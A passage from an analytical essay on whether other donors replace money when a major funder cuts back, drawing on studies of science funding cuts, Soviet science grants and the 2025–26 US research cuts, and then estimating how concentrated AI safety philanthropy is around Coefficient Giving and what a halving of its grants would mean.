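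MacArthur's other exits provide a better comparison. The foundation was also winding down its Big Bets on criminal justice and climate, with advance notice, closing grants, training and conversations with other funders. Inside Philanthropy reported in 2024 that those conversations had already led to new support in both fields. For example, MacArthur helped the Alliance for Tribal Clean Energy, a climate grantee, win a $1.5m grant from a joint fund. Inside Philanthropy reported no similar success in nuclear security.

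MacArthur had supplied about a quarter of the money for criminal justice reform between 2014 and 2018, not far below its share of nuclear funding. But criminal justice had recently attracted new donors, while nuclear security had few. This suggests that introductions help when there are other funders to meet, and that a departing foundation can't easily draw new ones into a field in three years. The comparison is informal, and neither of the other two programmes had finished by then.

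MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start, communicate clearly about it and keep coordinating with the remaining funders. MacArthur had ended its programme earlier than planned, and Tierney said nobody he knew in the field had expected it. Hewlett's evaluators reported similar complaints about its exit, and *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit* (Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) describes how Hewlett used the findings to plan later exits.

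Some people didn't want the old budget restored unchanged. Toma argued that some funders kept favourite organisations on "philanthropic life-support" and that the exit gave weaker ones a reason to merge or close. Founders Pledge added that a new donor could use the crisis to steer the field towards better work. But the loss of funding is most dangerous for organisations that depended on MacArthur and had no other major funder, and these aren't necessarily the least useful. Some may have been doing work that nobody else would pay for.

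## What happens to research when a science funder cuts back?

A scientist who loses a grant can usually apply to more funders than a nuclear policy group can. American universities received more than $40bn from the federal government for research in 2017 and another $16bn from private sources, according to *Money for Something* (Murciano-Goroff and Ross, 2019). But private funders would have had to give about 25% more to replace a 10% federal cut.

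Several studies of science funding also examine losses directly, unlike most research on charities. They follow scientists who missed out on a grant, whose field lost federal money, whose grants arrived late, or whose government almost stopped paying for science.

### Do private funders follow the government?

Payne (2009) argues in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* that donors to research have particular reason to treat a government grant as a sign of quality, because other scientists usually review the proposals. Her earlier study of American universities supports this. She estimated that an extra dollar of federal research funding raised private donations by 65 cents at research universities, but lowered them by 9 cents at universities that offered nothing above a master's degree and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges.

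Payne used fixed effects and instrumental variables to correct for factors that attract both grants and donations, such as a university's improving reputation. If that correction was incomplete, the true effect at research universities is probably below 65 cents.

A later study, *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Each extra federal dollar for the life sciences brought universities another 33 cents from private funders and from state and local governments. The study also treats federal grants as a signal to other funders, and cites results for lower-ranked universities and those that don't award PhDs. Other funders probably know less about these universities, so they should learn more from a federal grant. Yet Payne found that donations fell at similar universities. Both results may be right, because Payne counted private donations,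 which can pay for things other than research, while the later study counted research spending.

In *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, Gannaway, Heutel and Price examined every private donation to one large public university between 1938 and 2012. Research grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, led to more donations but a smaller average donation, so the total did not necessarily rise. Other federal research funding had neither effect.

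These studies estimate how other funding responds to ordinary changes in federal funding, and don't isolate large cuts. If a cut had the opposite effect of an increase, a research university that lost $10m of federal money would lose another $3.3m to $6.5m from other funders, a replacement rate of −0.33 to −0.65.

A general cut might do less damage than that. Donors learn from a grant that reviewers preferred one university's proposal to another's. If Congress halves the budget for a whole field, every university in it loses money and donors learn nothing new about any one of them. They might still take the cut as a sign that the field matters less, but these studies don't measure that judgement.

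### When one field loses federal money

Evidence from actual cuts suggests private funders replace some of the money. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, uses records of everyone paid from research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It identifies 61 federal programmes, each covering a narrow field, whose funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. It compares about 1,300 people who had relied on those programmes with 16,700 who had relied on programmes without such a cut.

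The cuts reduced researchers' total funding by 14%. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29%.

These figures imply that private funders replaced roughly 21% of the money researchers lost from other sources. On average, 13% of a researcher's funding came from private sources, so for someone with $100,000, a 29% rise in private money adds about $3,800. If total funding still fell by $14,000, the researcher must have lost about $17,800 from other sources. The private share was probably higher in fields that companies and foundations already supported. If it was 25%, the same calculation gives a replacement rate of 34%. In fields with no private funding before or after the cut, the rate was zero.

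These cuts were temporary and unrelated to trends in the field. That matters because governments sometimes cut a budget when private funding is already growing. In 2004 the United States reduced a defence agency's funding for university computer science from $214m to $123m, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more research. Someone who compared private funding before and after that cut might conclude that companies had replaced the government's money, when their growing support had helped cause the cut. Babina and colleagues found no such trend before the cuts they studied.

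They also found that large increases in federal funding had roughly the opposite effects, although those estimates were less precise. Unlike the estimates for health aid, these provide some evidence that the response to a cut in research funding mirrors the response to an increase. But private funders may respond differently to a lasting cut. A company might pay for a project until government funding returns, but be less willing to pay for it indefinitely.

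The new money also led researchers to publish about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more often cited. Their chance of founding a high-tech company in a given year fell by about 80% of its average level. They became about twice as likely to appear on a patent, but other inventors cited the extra patents less.

The contracts help explain this pattern. Companies usually claim broad rights to the research they fund, while federal agencies generally let researchers publish their results or start a business with them. Of the patents from this research that private companies owned, more than 40% belonged to a company that had funded the inventor's work, compared with the 1.6% that Babina and colleagues would expect by chance.

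Foundations also favor some kinds of research over others. In *Funding CRISPR*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues (2022) examined papers on CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. American government agencies funded research on both the bacterial system and the tool, while most of the large philanthropic funders concentrated on the tool. If philanthropists replaced withdrawn government money, biologists might therefore do less of the basic research that makes new tools possible.

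### Rejected applicants and their staff

An individual researcher who misses out on a grant seems to lose surprisingly little. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for R01 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000, using the NIH's scores to find people whose applications were similar. A grant worth about $1.7m led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase on the 14 papers that unsuccessful applicants typically published in that time.

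Jacob and Lefgren suggest that scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere, and present some evidence for this. If so, the 7% measures the difference between having an NIH grant and having the next best source of funding. It is a poor guide to what would happen to a scientist with no funding.

The effect may be small for other reasons. Applicants who publish almost three papers a year probably have several projects under way, so they can keep publishing results from earlier grants. Some may win an NIH grant on a later attempt. The comparison works best for applicants near the cutoff, so the effect might be larger for the strongest proposals.

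Junior scientists seem to depend more on a single award. An earlier version of the study, Jacob and Lefgren (2007), also covered NIH fellowships for postdocs. A fellowship led to about one additional publication too, but postdocs published less to begin with, so this was an increase of about 20%.

Tham and colleagues studied NIH payments that arrived more than a month late and found much more serious effects on careers. About half of the people who dropped out of US employment appear to have left the country, and this group became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues in laboratories whose funding had continued, with the largest losses among students, postdocs and other staff below faculty level.

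A month's delay looks more damaging than losing an entire grant mainly because the studies followed different people. Jacob and Lefgren's R01 applicants usually run laboratories, while Tham and colleagues followed everyone on the payroll. Suppose a professor loses a grant and lets two postdocs go. A year later the professor wins money from a foundation, hires two new postdocs, and soon publishes at the old rate. A study of professors would find almost no harm, although the two postdocs who were let go might have left science.

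The timing of grants also determines which researchers a cut harms. In Babina and colleagues' study, cuts affected only people without a recent award, because the others still had money from existing grants. A longer cut would reach more researchers as their grants ended, so the harm could be much smaller in the first year than in the fourth, even if the budget never fell further.

### Soviet science after the state stopped paying

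The Soviet Union had one of the world's largest scientific workforces, and the state paid for nearly all of it. After the country collapsed in 1991, many leading scientists emigrated and thousands of others left science (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). By 1993 the number of researchers in Russia had fallen by 6.5% at the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the important basic research, by 31% in industry, and by 35% in higher education. Some scientists who remained earned as little as $7 a month, and others received no salary.

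In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100m to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began by giving more than 26,000 of them emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary. These grants cost only about $13m in total.

The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it used a simple rule. Scientists received $500 if they applied, had published at least three articles in qualifying journals since the start of 1988, had little other income, and said they intended to spend most of 1993 on research. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) used this rule to measure the effects of the grants. Suppose two otherwise similar physicists each published two articles in 1992 and one earlier. If the first physicist's earlier article came out in 1988 and the second's in 1987, only the first had enough recent articles to qualify.

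The table shows her estimates for scientists near this cutoff. She counted people as still in science if they published at least one paper during the period.

| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Publications, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still in science, 1998–2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

The grants did the most to keep people in science when they had few alternatives. They had a large effect outside Moscow but no clear effect in Moscow, where scientists could more easily find other grants or better-paid jobs. It was also easier to arrange a visa and a flight in Moscow, and there the grants reduced emigration among scientists who kept publishing by 32 percentage points.

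These estimates may be too large. Many eligible scientists never applied, and some people whom Ganguli placed below the cutoff did receive a grant, so the share with grants rose by only 15 percentage points at the cutoff. To estimate the effect of a grant, she had to scale up the difference between the groups more than sixfold, which also magnifies any error. In a simpler comparison of everyone just above and just below the cutoff, whether or not they received a grant, eligible scientists published about 20% more per year. That understates the effect of the money, but 20% is still a large increase for a single payment of $500.

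The money may not have been the only cause. A grant from a famous foreign donor could also have given scientists confidence, helped them make contacts abroad, or made them expect more support. Still, a grant that keeps someone in science through the worst year could affect their output for a decade. The published version of the study, Ganguli (2017), also found lasting effects and concluded that science funding can achieve a lot when it is scarce.

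Ganguli roughly calculates that each extra publication in the former Soviet Union cost about $100, whereas a $1.7m NIH grant led to just one. Low Russian salaries explain only part of this gap, because one year's pay led to nearly five extra publications there, while $1.7m could pay several American researchers for years. The main reason is probably that the Americans who missed out on NIH grants had other funders, while most of the Soviet scientists didn't.

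The grants fell far short of the state's budget. Soros reportedly hoped that they would also persuade Western governments to help, which would have made him a lead donor. Western governments did set up programmes for former Soviet scientists, but a key motive was fear that some would sell their knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so those governments might have acted without him.

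### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

American scientists have recently faced a much smaller shock than the Soviet collapse, but it affected many fields at once. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal agencies cancelled and delayed grants. The number of researchers who won an R01 fell 24%, from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to NIH figures in AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. The share of applicants who succeeded fell from 26% to 19% among those who finished their degrees in the past ten years, and from 27% to 20% among established researchers.

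This happened partly because the NIH changed how it pays for grants. A four-year grant of $250,000 a year used to take $250,000 from each year's budget. Now, for many of its grants, the NIH must set aside the full $1m in the first year. With $10m for new grants, it could start 40 under the old system but only 10 under the new one. The agency can therefore spend as much as before while supporting far fewer people. The number of new grants could recover once the NIH has finished paying instalments on old ones, but that won't help laboratories that close before then.

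The figures on the wider loss are less reliable. *118,000 Science Workers Gone, Grant Obligations Down 24 Percent* (Cummings, 2026), a blog post for a grant-writing service called Granted, describes a report by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. According to the post, science agencies committed $112.6bn to project grants in the 2025 financial year, 24% less than the year before, which implies a fall of about $36bn. But the $112.6bn must include more than academic research, because American universities and research institutes received nearly $115bn for basic and applied research from all sources combined in 2023.

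Congress then rejected most of the further cuts the administration wanted. *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (Feder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Congress passed a nearly flat research budget instead of one that would have cut basic and applied research by an estimated 37%. Based on the 2017 figures, a cut of that size would have cost universities about $15bn a year.

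Philanthropic foundations and other nonprofits gave about 15% of the $115bn in 2023, or roughly $17bn, so they would have had to almost double their giving to replace it. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) gives an older, higher estimate of about $30bn a year to research institutions, but this includes money for other purposes. Only 30% to 40% of donations to universities were specifically for research.

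Foundations and universities have offered bridge funding, which is meant to support researchers until they find something more lasting.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Foundation | $55m | About 400 postdocs in 25 fields |
| Simons Foundation | $45m | Three years' salary for 55 new junior faculty |
| Simons Foundation | $33.7m | Larger programmes for research collaborations and less-supported institutions |
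| Research Corporation for Science Advancement | $0.8m | 11 scientists with lost or delayed funding |
| Johns Hopkins University | $60m a year for two years | Its own researchers and students |

The foundations' grants in the table come to about $135m, or 0.4% of the $36bn. If only a quarter of the $36bn was academic research money, the grants come to 1.5% of that research money. Other foundations have given money too, so the full share is higher. Private donors replaced a similarly tiny part of the lost foreign aid.

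Not all of this money was new. The Moore Foundation's $55m was part of the $210m or more it spent on science in 2025, so some of it may have come from other scientists' grants. The Simons Foundation, by contrast, said it would give more than usual. In a survey that Feder describes, nearly 80% of science funders had changed their grantmaking in response to the federal cuts or were considering it. But a funder can change which scientists it supports without spending more.

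Johns Hopkins is a grantee using its own money to cover lost funding. It receives more than $1bn a year in federal research funding, according to Cummings, so $60m would cover a loss of at most 6% of that funding. It can do this for two years, which only delays the problem unless federal funding returns.

Even so, bridge funding could do more good than the share of the loss it covers suggests. Much of it supports junior researchers, who suffered most in Tham and colleagues' study. The Moore Foundation's support works out at about $138,000 per postdoc, far less than the cost of replacing a laboratory's R01. Soros's grants worked the same way, keeping people in science without trying to restore the old budget. It is too early to tell whether the American grants will have a similar effect.

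Other funders won't reach everyone. In a survey reported by Granted, only 35% of researchers with cut or delayed grants had got all their funding back, and some had closed their laboratories. The 35% probably includes people whose federal grants resumed, so it doesn't measure how often other funders helped. According to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*, a study in the medical journal JAMA found that Black and Hispanic researchers lost the most NIH support.

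### Why one scientist can find money when a whole field can't

In Jacob and Lefgren's study, scientists who missed out on NIH grants appeared to find other support. This doesn't show that scientists would cope well with a large cut. A single rejected applicant barely affects how much money other funders have left, but when thousands lose their grants together, they compete for the same money.

Suppose a field has 100 equally good laboratories, each needing one grant. The government funds 60, and other funders support 30 of the remaining 40. A laboratory that the government rejects therefore has a 75% chance of finding other money. The table shows what happens if the government cuts back while the other funders still give 30 grants.

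| Government grants | Other grants | Chance that a rejected laboratory finds other money | Laboratories with no grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 75% | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 43% | 40 |
| 0 | 30 | 30% | 70 |

The field's replacement rate is zero in both cuts because the other funders never give more. Yet a researcher who followed rejected laboratories before the cut would find that three-quarters of them had replaced the government's money, each by winning a grant that would otherwise have gone to another laboratory. After the government left completely, 30% of laboratories would still have funding, which could look like partial replacement in a survey of former government grantees.

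The field's rate rises above zero only if other funders increase their total giving. Babina and colleagues' results suggest that they do, but only in fields where they were already active, and only by enough to replace perhaps a fifth to a third of a temporary cut. Each of those cuts affected a narrow field, so companies and foundations could concentrate on the researchers who needed help. If many fields lost money at once, these funders would have less to offer each one.

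Funders don't usually change their giving much from year to year. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69% of philanthropic grants to science and higher education between 2010 and 2019 were repeated by the same funder the next year, and that the typical amount hardly changed even after seven years. This makes an institution's existing donors fairly dependable, but it suggests that few will give much more when another funder leaves. These figures predate the federal cuts, which may have changed how some donors behave.

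Institutions also share many of their funders. Harvard received grants from 372 foundations in 2019 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 284, and 113 of these supported both. If both universities lose federal money, they will ask many of the same foundations for help. The Simons Foundation has already seen a huge increase in applications to its mathematics and physics programmes. Individual scientists may find it even harder to keep a foundation's support because, as the physicist Mark Raizen told Feder, foundations often lose interest once an idea no longer seems risky.

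A scientist can also replace a lost grant by changing subject. Andrew Feig of the Research Corporation for Science Advancement expects that researchers working outside the administration's priorities will need to do this. Those priorities include quantum information and AI, though not necessarily AI safety. Someone who moves from climate science to quantum computing may publish as much as before. A study of that person's output would then find little harm, even though climate science had lost both the grant and the scientist.

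## How dependent is AI safety research on its largest funders?

AI safety groups have far fewer places to apply for grants than large universities, which get them from hundreds of foundations. Manifund, a platform that passes donors' money on to AI safety projects, lists 13 funders, including itself, in the main table of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November). The table leaves out governments and AI companies' own research teams.

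| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45m | 2 |
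| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15m | $40m | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $11m | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | 2 |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 1 |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | 140 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined giving rises from $157m to $852m.

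Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share and adding up the squares:

effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (sum of squared shares)

Four funders that each gave a quarter of the money would score 4. The funders in the table score 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so the 2026 money is about as concentrated as it would be if three funders had each given a third.

### How reliable are these shares?

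Most of the 2026 figures are plans or estimates. Longview's $200m comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, says it will give "up to" $100m.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest unknown. In June it said it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it hadn't published the recipients. It does name the recipients of other grants. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026), for example, lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50m to explore how AI can help local communities. AI resilience also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so AI safety researchers may receive only part of the $250m.

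Some of Coefficient's $1bn may not be for AI either, because Manifund describes it as money for "catastrophic risks". However, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately. It reports $168m for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and says it is on track to commit more than $1bn in 2026. That makes it more likely that the full $1bn is for AI. Manifund's 2025 figure is higher, at $409m, and is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. With $351m, Coefficient's 2025 share would be 69%.

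The next table shows how its 2026 share depends on these uncertain figures.

| Assumption | Coefficient's share in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's figures are all correct | 54% |
| $150m of Coefficient's $1bn is for biosecurity | 50% |
| Longview gives $60m again instead of $200m | 58% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 62% |
| Longview gives $60m and the OpenAI Foundation nothing | 68% |

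Missing values affect Coefficient's share less. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and gave out over $30m in its first 18 months. If Astralis gave $20m of that in 2025, Coefficient's share for the year would be 70%. The table also omits smaller funders such as the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7m in 2025.

Double counting also has little effect on Coefficient's share. Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows, for example when AISTOF makes grants through Manifund. Removing Manifund and BlueDot from the 2026 total would raise that share by less than one percentage point.

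Coefficient's total counts commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they try to escape control, will receive more than $70m over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68m over three. If both grants are in the 2026 total, they add about $138m to it but give the two organisations only about $58m a year.

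### Whose money is it?

Coefficient mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supports other funds in the table. He is providing $29m of the $63m that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the other $34m. Both men also planned to support the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new service that helps donors choose grants together. Tallinn offered $10m if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5m.

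| Origin of the money | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | $1,034m | 56% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 13% |
| Longview's donors | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis's donors | $100m | 5% |
| Tallinn | $44m | 2% |
| All others | $124m | 7% |

When money from the same person counts as one source, the effective number of funders falls slightly, from 3.0 to 2.9.

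The first row treats all of Coefficient's AI money as Moskovitz and Tuna's. That could make it too high, because other donors also give on Coefficient's advice. They gave more than $200m in 2025 across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But as of November 2025, these donors had mostly supported global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. The row could also be too low. Lightcone Commons now expects its first round to total about $45m, roughly $20m more than donors had announced, and some of the extra money may be Moskovitz's.

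Other grantmakers depend on Coefficient directly. In 2025 Coefficient gave a three-year grant of $25.6m to BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety. In September 2026 it handed BlueDot its programme of grants for people changing careers, with money to run it. If Coefficient cut its support, BlueDot might have to make fewer grants, even though it has other donors.

Donors with separate fortunes may still share advisers. Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety by October 2025, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). If Coefficient stopped funding the field because it no longer believed in the work, these donors might stop for the same reason.

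A grantee's list of funders can therefore look more varied than it is. The research nonprofit FAR.AI named five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026): Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient has also funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, though the center may have used other money to support FAR.AI. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. If Coefficient left, FAR.AI probably could not rely on all four of the others.

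### Governments and AI companies

Governments pay for some of the same research, mostly at universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university-led work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Awards in its latest call are about $1.5m for one year. A university laboratory that lost a grant from Coefficient could apply, but a think tank could not. Replacing $500m would take more than 300 such awards.

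In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27m. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences contribute to it, so adding the whole fund to Manifund's table would count some private money twice. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing worth $250m over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents. Researchers can use it to run experiments but not to pay their salaries.

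AI companies employ their own safety researchers, who can study unreleased models and use far more computing power than most nonprofits can afford. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work also has commercial value.

AI companies rarely publish separate budgets for safety research, but even a small share of their spending would be large compared with philanthropic grants. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about 58% of it on computing, according to Mint's *Nvidia vs Anthropic shares*. If 1% of that computing went to safety research, it would cost about $98m for the quarter, nearly as much as Macroscopic plans to give in a year.

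A company could hire researchers who lost their grants, so safety research might continue even if no other donor replaced the money. But a company's employees can't check it independently, and it has little reason to pay people to campaign for stricter rules. Philanthropic money matters most for independent testing, policy work and journalism, which neither companies nor government research programmes are likely to support in full.

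### What if Coefficient halved its giving?

If Coefficient halved its planned $1bn for 2026, the other funders in Manifund's table would have to increase their total giving by 59%, from $852m to $1,352m, to replace the money. The table shows what would happen at different replacement rates.

| Replacement rate | Extra giving by others | Rise in others' giving | Field's total | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
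| 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,352m | 27% |
| 0.25 | $125m | 15% | $1,477m | 20% |
| 0.75 | $375m | 44% | $1,727m | 7% |
| 1 | $500m | 59% | $1,852m | 0 |

If Moskovitz and Tuna also halved their gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons, the cut would be $517m. Everyone else would then have to give 63% more to replace it.

Even if no other donor replaced the money, the field would have more than twice as much as in 2025. But grantees have been expanding quickly, often because Coefficient encouraged them to. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. An organisation that has hired people based on its 2026 budget can't easily return to its 2025 budget.

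Multi-year grants would delay some of the harm. If Coefficient halved only its new commitments, Redwood would still receive the rest of its two-year grant. Organisations whose grants were about to end would lose money first, as happened to American researchers after federal cuts.

Some of Coefficient's grants are also too large for most other funders to replace. It recently approved $160m for Resolution, a new organisation that will research how to make AI systems follow human intentions. Of the other funders, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give more than that in total this year. BlueDot's largest grants, by comparison, are $200,000.

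### Who would choose the extra grants?

Coefficient writes that a lack of staff time is the main thing limiting its impact. The 12 other funders together have the equivalent of about 65 full-time staff working on AI safety and expect to give about $13m per full-time position. At that rate, they would need about 38 more full-time staff to give another $500m.

Coefficient also gives about $13m per person, so halving its budget would free about as many people as the other funders would need. These people could advise other donors or work for them, and because they already know the grantees, they could recommend renewals faster than newcomers. A shortage of grantmakers would be a much bigger obstacle if they left the field instead.

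Funders can also use part-time grantmakers. SFF relied on 12 in 2026, and its main round recommended $63m after an initial estimate of $14m to $28m. But Ethan Ashkie, who runs the organisation that administers the round, said confusion had delayed decisions and that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go ahead.

A little-known group that loses its grant from Coefficient may have few other funders to approach. Only six of the 12 take general applications, according to Manifund: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142m, about a sixth of the other funders' total, and at least $34m of that comes from Moskovitz. Most of the rest find grantees themselves or invite applications on particular subjects. Macroscopic accepts emailed proposals but doesn't answer most of them.

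### Work that other funders won't support

Other funders may not want to pay for the work that Coefficient drops, even if they have enough money and staff. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, and Astralis on Europe and Asia. Macroscopic's interests within AI include misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. A group advising the US Congress on AI regulation might not fit any of these funders' priorities.

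Anthropic plans a new charitable fund, but says that none of the Anthropic shares the fund holds will be used to pay for lobbying or political giving. That would exclude some policy work, although a group that does such work might still receive money for its research.

Some organisations already manage without funding from Coefficient Giving. Its main funding partner, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that work on AI policy.

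Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient, reported the accusation in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* According to the article, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, are unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic's shares.

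A cut by Coefficient wouldn't affect these groups directly, but they could lose money if their own donors moved it to Coefficient's former grantees, and those donors may be especially hard to replace. Tallinn is especially important because he favours work to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches.

### Limits on taking AI companies' money

Some of the most independent organisations refuse money from people at AI companies. METR, which tests how dangerous AI systems could be, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is usually stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, refuses donations from companies that develop the most advanced AI and their employees. Astralis also takes no money from major AI companies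 or their staff, so it couldn't pass such money on to grantees.

Other organisations have fewer restrictions on who can fund them. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer reported that FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policies on donations from these companies' employees.

A high replacement rate for the field could therefore hide serious losses at organisations that monitor AI companies. If Anthropic's employees replaced the whole $500m, METR still couldn't take their money. Other donors could help by moving their support from organisations that accept money from AI companies to those that don't, but they would have to notice the problem and be willing to leave their current grantees.

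### When share prices fall

Many donors' fortunes depend on technology companies, so several might cut their giving at once. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% and the Nasdaq Composite index by 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell in the same sell-off as Anthropic's (Business Today, *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO*). A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce the wealth of both Moskovitz and the new donors who might have replaced his money.

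Other investments may not protect donors either. The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026) reports that gold fell and bitcoin reached its lowest price in more than two years. Cryptocurrency fortunes have funded AI safety in the past, and their owners would have lost money at the same time. However, Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026) describes prices diverging on 25 November.

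If Moskovitz and Tuna, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn all cut their giving by 30%, the field would lose $398m, or 22% of its expected funding. The remaining funders would have to give 76% more to replace it, and they might have lost money themselves.

But wealthy donors don't have to give less whenever share prices fall. In late 2025 Moskovitz had about $11bn and Good Ventures had about $10bn, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Even if both lost 30%, together they would still have almost 15 times the $1bn that Coefficient plans to commit to AI this year, though they also support many other causes. The couple have said they want to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, which should make them less likely to cut their giving to protect it.

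The OpenAI Foundation may be less able to ignore a fall in value because so much of its wealth is in one company. OpenAI has also delayed listing its shares on the stock market, which could make them harder to sell. The foundation might therefore have trouble increasing its grants at short notice, however much its stake is worth on paper.

### New donors

New donors could eventually make Coefficient much less important. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112bn at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Even if the share price halved, the pledge would be worth $56bn, 56 times what Coefficient plans to commit to AI safety this year. How much of the money goes to AI safety, and when, therefore matters more than ordinary changes in the share price.

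Anthropic's other employees have also pledged shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate of about $23bn for their pledges and about $53bn for the company's matching contributions. If charities received 5% of this $76bn each year and a tenth of that money went to AI safety, the field would gain $380m a year, about three-quarters of the lost $500m.

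Most of this money will not arrive soon. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and donors can leave money in donor-advised funds, which hold it until they choose a charity. Donors might also prefer to fund global health or animal welfare instead of AI safety. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, argues that Anthropic's employees may support similar organisations because they share colleagues, information, advisers and a financial interest in the company. If so, the field might remain almost as dependent on a single group as it is now, even with thousands of new donors.

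Gifts that Anthropic's employees would make anyway would reduce the effect of a cut, but they wouldn't count as replacement. Coefficient is already preparing for many new donors by helping organisations grow enough to use the money well. A future cut could therefore be partly a response to new donors, just as companies' growing support for computer science helped cause the American cut of 2004.

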